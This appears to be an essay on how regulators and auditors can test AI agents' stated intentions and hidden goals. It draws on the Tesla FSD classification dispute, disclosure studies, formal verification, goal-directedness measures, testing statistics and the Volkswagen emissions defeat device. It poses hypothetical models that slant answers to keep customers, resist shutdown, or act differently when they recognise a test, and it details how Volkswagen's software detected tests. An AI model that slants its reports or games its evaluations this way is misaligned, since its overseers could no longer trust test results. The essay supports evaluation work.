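In 2020 Tesla let a small group of customers try a beta version of the feature it sells as Full Self-Driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for testing autonomous vehicles, asked whether Tesla planned to relax human supervision once it released the software to the public. According to a report that Pixel Envy quotes in *Letters From Tesla's Counsel to California DMV Show Greater Wariness*, Tesla's first reply stressed the software's limits and explained that it could not recognise or respond to static objects. The letter, dated 20 November, also described capabilities that "firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability". A second letter, dated 14 December, described the "final release" to the public as Level 2.

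Tesla described FSD more boldly in public. In *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (JURIST, 2021), Koopman and the law professor William Widen compared that description clause by clause with the definition of Level 4.

| What Level 4 requires | Tesla's words |
|---|---|
| Sustained performance, not a momentary intervention | "conduct short and long distance trips" |
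| A set of conditions in which the feature is meant to work | "almost all circumstances" |
| An automated driving system, made up of hardware and software | "All new Tesla cars have the hardware needed", and "software updates" |
| The whole driving task, including watching the road | "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" |
| Reaching a safe state after a failure | The same phrase |
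| No expectation that a user will step in | The same phrase |
| Design intent | "The system is designed to be able to conduct" |

Widen and Koopman concluded that FSD was a Level 4 feature under test, or at least Level 3. Supervision by owners didn't change this, since under J3016 a manufacturer can't reclassify a prototype as Level 2 just because it has a test driver.

Tesla could have replied that the description was about a later product. The text refers to hardware that self-driving will need "in the future", and it makes unsupervised use depend on far better reliability and on regulators' approval. If the supervised public release is the finished feature, the design intent is Level 2, but if it is a stage on the way to a driverless car, the intent is Level 4. J3016 does little to settle this, because it defines a feature partly by its level and so provides no way to determine whether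 a supervised version and its driverless successor are one feature or two.

Widen and Koopman also looked at what the letters left out. Tesla promised not to "deploy" an autonomous feature without a permit, but it might not regard a test as a deployment. The November letter covered current capabilities but not intent, and the December letter concerned a final release that might never come. They found no unambiguous statement that the beta itself was Level 2. *Tesla Admits Current 'Full Self-Driving Beta' Will Always Be a Level 2 System*, a news report on the same correspondence, read a Tesla lawyer as saying almost exactly that. Whenever a developer denies that a product is an agent, an auditor could likewise check which version and period the denial covers.

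In *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021), Bryant Walker Smith, a legal commentator at Stanford, agreed "to a point" with Tesla's classification of FSD as driver assistance. He distinguished a system's functional level, which is what the developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. FSD's functional level was driver assistance, because it clearly needed an attentive driver, but its aspirational level was automated driving.

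Smith nevertheless concluded that California's testing rules applied, because the legislature had written them for testing autonomous vehicles with a human driver on board, and they would cover nothing if having a driver exempted a vehicle. He also noted that the edition of J3016 cited in California's regulations did not yet contain the sentence about test drivers. This omission weakens Widen and Koopman's argument from the wording of the standard, at least in California, but it does not weaken an argument from the purpose of the law.

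The two analyses also led to different accusations. Widen and Koopman argued that the beta users did not qualify as Tesla's test drivers, because they drove their own cars, and that Tesla was therefore deploying an autonomous vehicle without a permit. Smith thought Tesla had designated these customers as testers and was breaking the rules on testing. Neither analysis gave the DMV anything to measure on the road, since even Smith's functional level depends on what the developer assumes.

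### Still Level 2 in 2026

In January 2022 Hawkins reported in The Verge that the DMV was "revisiting" its decision not to regulate the FSD beta. The department also challenged Tesla's advertising in a complaint that, according to CarExpert's *Tesla demos Full Self-Driving technology to US regulator*, cited the sentence about a system "designed to be able to conduct" trips with no action by the driver. Widen and Koopman had used that sentence as proof of what Tesla intended, while the DMV used it as an example of misleading marketing. Both uses may be fair, since a company can reveal its aim and mislead people about its current product in the same sentence.

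The California DMV won its case against Tesla, announcing in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) its decision that the company had used the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" (FSD) misleadingly. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026), the DMV had threatened to suspend Tesla's sales in the state but dropped the threat once the company phased out the Autopilot brand and made clear when FSD needs supervision.

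In the United States the feature is now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), and it was still Level 2 in August 2026. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes an Uber driver in San Francisco who estimated that he used it about 95% of the time. In Europe, Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version in April 2026 and emphasised that a car with the feature "is not self-driving". Tesla began calling it "Tesla Assisted Driving" there in October, while seeking approval from more countries.

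Six years after the letters, the dispute has changed how Tesla describes the feature more than how the feature is classified. Any rule that relies on intention has a serious weakness, because a company whose statements conflict can remove the conflict by rewriting its website, without changing the software. An AI developer could relabel its "autonomous agent" as an "assistant" just as quickly.

### What stated intentions are good for

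Intentions are still worth recording because they take almost no effort to write down and are available before there is a system to test. Recording them matters most for early prototypes. If regulators classified cars only by what they can do unaided, a self-driving prototype that needed constant human intervention would count as driver assistance and be exempt from the testing rules when it was most dangerous. Similarly, a regulator could learn from a planning document that the search tool is scheduled for next spring, and so that today's evidence about the forecasting model will soon be out of date.

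A stated intention also assigns responsibility. If the forecasting company writes that insurers' staff must read every forecast before acting on it, a regulator can ask what the company did to make that happen. The statement alone isn't enough, because Koopman's work shows that people supervise automation less well as it gets more reliable. A driver whose car has stopped at 999 stop signs in a row is unlikely to be ready to brake at the thousandth. Koopman therefore wants driver monitoring that helps people stay attentive and makes the car respond when they don't. Tesla now uses a camera inside the car to judge whether the driver is watching the road. An auditor can test this camera to check whether the design supports the company's intention that drivers pay attention.

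Statements against the maker's own interest are particularly strong evidence. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company released the beta publicly because it could not test every hardware configuration in all conditions internally. Smith quoted this as evidence that Tesla was using its customers for testing, which California regulates. Tesla's admission that the beta missed static objects, by contrast, supported the company's case for Level 2, even though it sounds like a concession. The same is true of a statement by Tesla staff, recorded in a DMV memo that International Business Times quoted, that Musk was "extrapolating" when he spoke of Level 5. The staff were contradicting their chief executive, but doing so in front of a regulator helped Tesla. An auditor should consider how each statement could have harmed the speaker with the audience that heard it.

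Contradictory statements are useful even when none of them is clearly true. Koopman (2021), in *Is Tesla Full Self Driving Level 2, or Level 4?*, pointed out that if FSD was Level 2, Tesla risked trouble over advertising that led customers to expect more, and if it was Level 4, Tesla had to follow the testing rules. The DMV's later case over marketing showed that the first risk was real. An AI developer that sells "autonomy" to customers and denies it to a regulator can face the same choice if somebody compares the two sets of documents.

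### How much developers disclose

Anyone without legal powers or a contract has to rely on what developers publish, and developers publish little about safety. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 items of information about each of the 30 products they studied, as of 31 December 2025. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, about a sixth. For the eight items on safety, evaluation and social impact, they found nothing for 135 of 240 entries, or 56%.

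The missing information includes the records that would be most useful for checking a company's claims. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23. The index's *Further Details* page identifies 13 products with frontier levels of autonomy, but safety evaluations of the agent itself had been published for only four of them. Most other evaluations covered the underlying model, so they are weak evidence of how the model behaves inside a scaffold. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight safety items, while Manus and the products of Moonshot, a Chinese company, each had information on only one.

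Developers tend to publish statements of intent. They cited a general safety framework for half of the products. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer said such frameworks sound reassuring but provide too little of the empirical evidence that people need to understand the risks. Twenty products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent, but only nine had a documented sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do.

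These figures measure only what companies have published. Staufer and colleagues recorded "None found" when they found no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something was absent, so a company may well have unpublished tests. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. An auditor with a right to see internal documents would learn more, but a regulator who relied on public documents would often be unable to tell a careful developer from one that had done nothing.

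Reading documents is fairly repeatable. A second researcher reviewed all 1,350 entries, and the team had to resolve discrepancies in only 37. This is good evidence that people can agree on what developers have published, but it doesn't show whether they can agree on what the developers meant.

### What a proof about the scaffold covers

Scaffold code is ordinary software, so an auditor with access can read it and trace which requests it allows. For some properties, formal verification can give her stronger evidence than any test. Someone states the property mathematically and proves that it holds for every input within a given range. A separate program checks each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. This method suits claims that something never happens, which no number of passed tests can prove.

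Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). No auditor could read that much, but an auditor who understands exactly what the proofs establish doesn't need to.

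The proofs are fairly narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 specified entry points to the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error. The methods also apply to scaffold code, although the libraries are not agent scaffolds.

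Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, has already tried something similar on a scaffold. He had a Claude model formalise the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, and got 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, consider this a real success at finding bugs but not a demonstration that the code is correct. A proof covers only the formal model of the code and the properties that someone chose to state. If the formal model leaves out a way for the scaffold to open a network connection, the proof will not cover that connection. An auditor should therefore ask what has been proved, against which specification and on what assumptions, as Bhargavan (2026) documents for his own company's code in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*.

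For the forecasting product, someone might prove that the scaffold never runs more than 20 searches for one question, or never releases an answer without a record of a person's approval. One participant in the online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gave a similar example, a proof that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions at the same time. Properties like these hold whatever goals the model may have, because the scaffold enforces them from outside.

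Nobody can yet write a comparable specification for the model's goals. The weights are exact numbers, but no accepted formula identifies which ones would make a model try to keep its customers. Bengio and colleagues' consequence-invariance comes closest, but they concede that it is hard to certify. Many of the effects that worry people also depend on events outside the computer. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs need a complete set of rules to reason from, which we rarely have for the physical world. A proof about the forecasting scaffold could establish that it contacts only the sites on its list, but not what a port authority would do after reading a message the model left in one of those sites' contact forms.

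## Testing for goal pursuit in behaviour

Proofs about a scaffold do not establish what goals, if any, the model has, so a reviewer who wants evidence about them has to examine the system's behaviour. Ordinary use provides little evidence. For example, a forecasting model that is trying to keep its customers will usually give the same answers as one that isn't, because customers like accurate forecasts. The reviewer has to create situations where the two would behave differently.

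### From a suspicion to a test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Name a candidate goal precisely enough that two people would agree on whether an outcome achieves it.
2. Build situations in which a system pursuing the goal would act differently from one that isn't.
3. Check separately that the system is able to do what pursuing the goal would take.
4. Vary features that should make no difference to a system with this goal.
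5. Compare the results with a baseline that has no such goal.

The paired questions about cancelled contracts already cover the first two steps, with keeping the customer as the candidate goal. If the model is no more reassuring when a contract is at stake, it may not be pursuing that goal, or it may be unable to slant a forecast convincingly. To find out which, the reviewer can ask the model for the most reassuring forecast that an insurer would still believe. If it can write one, the paired answers are evidence that it doesn't tend to slant forecasts to keep customers. If it can't, the answers may only reflect a lack of ability, which the next version may not share.

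Researchers distinguish a system's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system that tries to prevent its own shutdown but may not know the commands that would work. Another system might be able to prevent its shutdown when told to, but never try otherwise. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) shows that predictions of a system's performance improve when they account for propensities as well as capabilities.

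Propensities also need a different kind of scale, because more of a propensity is not always better. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), each task suits a range of a propensity, and a system should fail if it falls below or above that range. For example, the upgraded forecasting product could show too little persistence by giving up after one failed search, or too much by going on to fill in the port authority's contact form.

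The fourth step guards against mistaking a reaction to wording for a goal. If the model is more reassuring about contracts only when the customer writes in capital letters, the goal of keeping customers is a poor explanation for its behaviour. Arghal and colleagues applied the same idea by rotating and reflecting a grid that a language model had to navigate.

For the baseline, the reviewer could add a third version of each question, in which the customer says bad news would make them cancel a holiday. A model that is equally reassuring about holidays and contracts is probably just responding sympathetically.

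Summerfield and colleagues explain what can go wrong without such comparisons. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long and only asked for an orange. The researchers had not ruled out the simpler hypothesis that apes make signs more or less at random until food arrives.

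A tester can directly instruct a language model to pursue a goal. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told the model to achieve its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. A reviewer who included that instruction in her test would be prompting the persistence she was testing for.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison with a goalless baseline into a calculation. A device hypothesis is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent hypothesis consists of a goal and the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Every hypothesis gives some probability to the actions that the observer saw. Averaging these probabilities over all the device hypotheses, weighted by their prior plausibility, gives M_d, and doing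 the same for the agent hypotheses gives M_g. If devices and agents start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | y, x) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x))

where x is the sequence of inputs and y the sequence of actions.

They tried this on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each device's move depended on its previous move and whatever was directly in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion rules. Each agent had one of four goals, one for each balloon, and could make mistakes with any frequency. The scores in the table are negative logarithms of M_d and M_g, so a lower score means a better fit.

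| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the magenta balloon, the difference of about 6.9 means an agent is roughly 940 times as likely as a device. A system can take a clumsy path to the blue balloon and still count as an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach and getting there at all is strong evidence of trying.

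The formula gives a 92% probability that the random path came from a device, even though neither explanation fits the path well. A model that gave each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would score 138.6, better than either. The formula only ranks the explanations that the observer includes, so a reviewer should also include pure chance.

The choice of agent hypotheses matters just as much. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed that an agent would keep the same goal throughout, the agent score was 92.1 and the device score was 64.5. When they allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent score fell to 30.3 and the verdict changed from device to agent.

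A developer who wanted the verdict "device" could therefore get it by offering weak agent hypotheses. For the upgraded forecasting product, a fair device hypothesis might be "after a failed search, change one keyword, and after three failures, stop". Both sides would have to agree on it before seeing the search logs. Nobody could list every simple rule a language model might be following, so a verdict of "agent" would always be provisional.

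### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a verdict. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The evaluator first names a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. A system could pursue U well or badly, so they build a model of behaviour for every possible level of success. Each model is the most random behaviour that reaches its level, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond the goal and how well it does. The score is the amount by which the best of these models predicts the system's behaviour better than random guessing:

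MEG_U(π) = max over π_m of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_m(D | Pa_D) − log (1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses actions in each situation, and π_m ranges over the models. D stands for each decision, Pa_D for what the system can observe when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| for the number of options. E_π is the average over the system's actual behaviour. With natural logarithms, the score is in nats, a unit of information.

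Suppose a mouse has two exits, with cheese behind one of them, and takes the cheese exit 90% of the time. With a single choice between two exits, there is a model for every rate of choosing cheese, and the best predictor is the one that says 90%. Its average log probability is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.693. The difference is 0.368, so the mouse scores about 0.37 nats out of a possible 0.69. In MacDermott and colleagues' own example, the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19. Going from 80% to 90% therefore nearly doubles the score.

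A mouse that takes the cheese exit only 10% of the time also scores 0.37, because avoiding cheese so reliably is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that an evaluator can give avoidance a negative score to distinguish it from pursuit. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options, so evaluators can't directly compare raw scores from tests of different sizes.

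MEG compares the goal only with chance. A mouse that turned towards the strongest smell by reflex would get the full 0.69, although Orseau and colleagues' method might well classify it as a device. A high score is therefore good evidence that the behaviour is not due to chance, but the reviewer also needs to compare the goal with a rival rule before she can say that the behaviour is more than a reflex.

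The result also depends heavily on which outcomes the evaluator measures. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues advise against scoring a language model on the text it produces. If the evaluator leaves out the outcome the system is really pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low.

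One of their theorems shows that if a system's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, the system will appear at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate outcome as towards the distant one. Suppose the forecasting model's answers affect next year's renewals only through what customers believe after reading them. A reviewer who suspects the model of pursuing renewals doesn't have to wait a year, because the pursuit should already be visible in how the model steers those beliefs.

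So far, the evidence that MEG works comes from small grid worlds. Computing MEG requires running many alternative policies in the same environment, which may be impractical for a product that searches the open web.

### Separating inability from lack of a goal

A hungry mouse with a poor sense of smell would get a low MEG score, since it would often choose the wrong exit. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a system with what it could achieve if it made full use of its abilities:

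GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π_c] − E[R_π₀])

R is the result on the task, such as the height of a tower, and π is the system's actual policy. The baseline π₀ picks actions at random. The maximum is over all policies π_c with the system's level of capability, c. A score of 1 means the system fully uses its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to average 17.4 cm but actually averages 16.6 cm, it scores 1.6 / 2.4, or about 0.67.

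To find the 17.4, Everitt and colleagues used a separate test to measure each model's errors in estimating the height of one block. They then simulated, 10,000 times, a builder that makes errors of this size but always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The other three tasks, each with its own ability tests, were to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, to build those towers despite random disruptions and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia, and to do all of this without knowing the heights beforehand.

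"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most did not make full use of their abilities, even in tasks with five blocks or fewer. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without taking them.

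The correction reveals a difference between two groups of models that a plain success rate would have missed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes when building towers under disruption, but they scored close to 1 because they made similar mistakes when building was their only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built requested towers almost perfectly when that was their only task, but did no better than the others on the larger task, so they scored lower.

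Even if models get worse as a conversation gets longer, that does not fully explain the results. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the separate steps in one long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to organise the task themselves.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a further test in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model, but eight models and a handful of block puzzles are limited evidence. Everitt and colleagues want hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. None of the eight models is current, and the newer "reasoning" models of the time were hard to test because they often invented the environment's replies.

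Instructions also changed the results. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. A reviewer therefore has to test the product with the system prompt it will have when deployed.

A developer could not use a low score as evidence that its system has no goals, because the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that hurries through its measurements may be pursuing another goal that its training rewarded, such as giving a short answer.

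A reviewer could adapt the formula to a goal that nobody assigned. Suppose the forecasting model, when told to reassure a customer, can raise its stated chance of a port reopening by 20 percentage points without the customer noticing. If it raises the figure by one point when a customer threatens to cancel, and nobody has asked for reassurance, it is using a twentieth of its demonstrated ability. This score would be far more informative than "no significant effect", but nobody has validated it, and it assumes that the model did its best when told to reassure the customer.

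### Which objections careful design can answer

Rajcic and Søgaard make several arguments against these measures, and against MEG in particular. Some concern goals that the system cannot affect. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other. The same holds for a stone, which cannot move, and for a mouse that will end up in a black hole whichever way it turns.

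MacDermott and colleagues had proved that MEG is zero when a system's decisions cannot influence the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that case, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. They are right, but a tester can avoid the problem by following the second step of the procedure and using only situations in which different actions lead to different results. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that taking capability into account, as Everitt and colleagues do, could help too. When no action makes a difference, that formula gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined and so can't be mistaken for evidence about the system's goals.

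A forecasting model without tools cannot copy itself to another server, whatever goals it has, so a reviewer who tests it for self-copying learns nothing about its goals.

Another argument concerns how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might be seeking any cheese, this piece of cheese, cheese right now, or relief from hunger. Adding a condition to a goal always produces a new goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which one a system has.

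Testers can often work out which goal a system has, because different goals lead to different actions. If a mouse goes after a piece of cheese, the tester can swap the cheese for another piece, or feed the mouse first, and see whether its behaviour changes. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a rat that wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one on one occasion, and the same big cheese and a small pink one on another. The two goals overlap but produce different behaviour.

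MacDermott and colleagues' experiments also show that a measure can pick out the more detailed goal. They widened the target area in a grid from one square to four and scored systems that played perfectly. The score for "reach any target square" fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because hitting an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But the systems always went to the nearest target squares. When an algorithm searched for the goal that best explained their movements, the score stayed between 32 and 36 at every target size.

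If two descriptions of a goal imply the same actions in every situation that a safety claim covers, the reviewer doesn't need to choose between them. It is still hard to think of the right descriptions, such as that the model flatters only its largest customers.

Test design helps least with the third argument, which is about several agents interacting. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice racing for the same cheese, each watching what the other does. If one turns away, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the first may be counting on that reasoning. MEG treats everything outside the system as a fixed environment. Methods from game theory can handle agents that respond to one another, but the calculation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

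A tester can replace the second mouse with one that follows a fixed script. This makes the problem manageable, but the result applies only to partners that behave like the script. If an insurer connects the forecasting product to its own purchasing agent, and the two adapt to each other, tests with scripted customers won't cover how they behave together.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that researchers should watch how behaviour develops in realistic simulations, looking for features such as persistence without first deciding what the goal is. They accept that existing measures can still be useful if evaluators state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. The measures are probably suitable for testing a safety claim about one named goal in one product, as long as the product doesn't interact with other agents.

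### Changing the situation instead of watching longer

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, are also dissatisfied with single scores but are more hopeful about testing. They argue that evaluators should study AI agents as behavioural scientists study people and animals, by changing the surroundings and observing how the behaviour changes.

Their starting point is that different processes can lead to the same result. Two negotiators may win the same discount, one by listening and the other by making threats. Let M be the outcome score and φ the property that the evaluator cares about, such as a system's strategy. M cannot identify φ if two policies, π_A and π_B, have the same M but a different φ. A behavioural test B has to make up for this:

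if φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B), then B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B), even though M(π_A) = M(π_B)

No finite test could distinguish every pair of systems that differ in their goals, but testing between two specific explanations of a system's behaviour is more realistic. Cherep and colleagues describe two customer-service agents that both leave customers satisfied, one by discussing the complaint and the other by immediately offering a refund. A tester can tell them apart by varying how complicated the complaint is. An agent that responds the same way to every complaint is probably following a script.

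They also cite research on simulated walking, in which a simple oscillator that used no sensor readings did about as well on standard benchmarks as controllers trained by machine learning. When the sensors became noisy, the trained controllers got much worse and the oscillator was unaffected. Only the noisy-sensor test showed which systems had been responding to their surroundings, though in this case the oscillator, which had not, was more reliable.

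For mathematical reasons, more observation can't always replace such tests. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine an AI that chooses treatments and knows exactly how each one works for its present patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure constant. They construct two sets of beliefs about the disease that fit everything anyone has observed but lead the AI to prefer opposite treatments for the new patients. More data about the present patients would never show which set the AI has, but testing it on a simulated patient with constant blood pressure could.

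Cherep and colleagues built software that makes this kind of test practical for agents that use the web. It sits between the agent and a website and alters one detail at a time, so any change in the agent's choices must come from that detail. In a shopping test, it varied prices, ratings and small prompts that nudge the buyer towards a product. Leading AI agents were far more sensitive to all of these than human shoppers were. If a developer says its agent looks for whatever suits the user best, but a badge next to a product changes the agent's choice, the stated goal describes its behaviour poorly.

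A reviewer could use the same technique on the upgraded forecasting product. She could block the best news site, put a more reliable source two links further away, or remove the customer's renewal date from the notes. If the product is trying to be accurate, the first two changes should alter its searches and the third should not. She needs control over the product's inputs to run this test, but not access to its weights.

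The case for such tests is more theoretical than empirical. Cherep and colleagues offer a research agenda, and their shopping experiments tested for biases in product choice, not hidden goals. They acknowledge that automated methods for inferring a strategy from a long list of actions may still be unreliable, and that researchers lack a systematic way to study agents that adapt to one another.

They also want developers to use the test results to train the model, then test the new version in new situations. This could improve the product, but it makes the test less reliable. A model trained on the cancelled-contract questions might learn to pass them and still slant its forecasts when a customer mentions a rival supplier. An outside reviewer should therefore publish her method but keep some of the test situations secret until the developer has submitted the final version.

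## How far a clean behavioural test can be trusted

Suppose the reviewer runs 300 secret pairs of questions about cancelled contracts on the final version of the forecasting model, and the model does not shade its answer in any of them. The company cannot conclude from this that the model never does so, because a test of this size would more likely than not miss a fault that appears once in 500 questions. The model may also have behaved well because something about the questions revealed that they were a test.

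### The rule of three

The reviewer can calculate how common the fault might still be. If the model shades its answer with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, she can rule out any p that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest p that she can't rule out satisfies

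(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean trials, the upper bound is 1%. If customers ask a million such questions, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 shaded answers. The reviewer would need about 3 million clean trials to lower the bound to one in a million. Computers could run that many, but someone would have to devise 3 million situations that differ from one another and still resemble real use.

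Small scoring errors can change the bound considerably. A single failure in 300 trials raises it from 1% to about 1.6%, so it matters if a reviewer dismisses one odd answer as a glitch. If the scoring method catches only half of all shaded answers, the bound for a clean run doubles to 2%.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Engineers who write software for aircraft faced this problem decades ago. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of a system to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing one copy of the system would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

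In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the usual ways to reduce the amount of testing needed and found that none worked. One is to have several teams write the same program separately and take a majority vote on the programs' outputs. Multiplying the versions' failure rates gives a very small number, but this is valid only if they fail independently, and confirming that would take about as much testing as the method was supposed to save. An AI developer who adds a second model to check the first and multiplies their error rates also assumes that the two fail independently.

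Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after seeing no failures. If she starts with no view about the failure rate, then after a long period without failures she should expect only about a 50% chance of getting through another period of the same length. For separate trials, if she initially considers every failure rate equally likely, the probability of m more clean trials after n clean ones is

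(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 300 clean trials, the next 300 have a 50% chance of being clean, and the next million have about a 0.03% chance. To be more confident, an evaluator needs other grounds for trusting the system, such as a design that makes the failure impossible.

Testing is still useful for more modest claims. A reviewer can use 3,000 clean trials to show that a fault occurs less than once in a thousand uses, if the assumptions behind the calculation hold.

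Trials are often not independent because evaluators reuse material. If the 300 pairs are 30 rewordings each of 10 originals, and the model treats all rewordings of an original alike, the reviewer effectively has 10 trials and a bound of about 26%. Trials can also affect one another through memory. A product that keeps notes might start to favour a customer only after months of correspondence, and 300 fresh starts would not reproduce that.

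The trials also have to be a random sample of real use. Suppose the model always shades its answers for one large customer who asks one question in every thousand. A random sample of 300 questions has a 74% chance of including none of that customer's questions. Deliberately testing questions from large customers would make the fault easier to find, but the result would no longer estimate how often the fault occurs in ordinary use. Real use also changes as customers find new purposes for the product, and hostile users look for questions on which it fails.

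### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

A system that behaves differently when tested can pass any number of trials. Volkswagen sold diesel cars that did this in the United States from model year 2009 to 2015. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. During the test, the cars kept nitrogen oxide emissions within the legal limit. On the road, their software cut back the emission controls.

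The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explained in its September 2015 notice of violation that the software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers, for example, can reach motorway speed without anyone turning the steering wheel.

For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and measured their emissions on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so neither the instruments nor road driving in general could explain the excess.

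The measurements did not show the cause, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It recalled the cars and updated their software, but California's regulator tested them again and found that their emissions were still too high. The company admitted what it had done in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the test-detecting software.

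In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) then worked out from the code how the cars recognised a test. The engine software contained pairs of curves that gave the minimum and maximum distance driven for each moment after the engine started. If the distance stayed between the two curves, the car was probably following an official test schedule, and the software kept the emission controls fully on. Once the distance left this range, the software switched to its road settings. The software's documentation described the mechanism as an acoustic function, so an auditor who relied on the documents would have had little reason to examine it.

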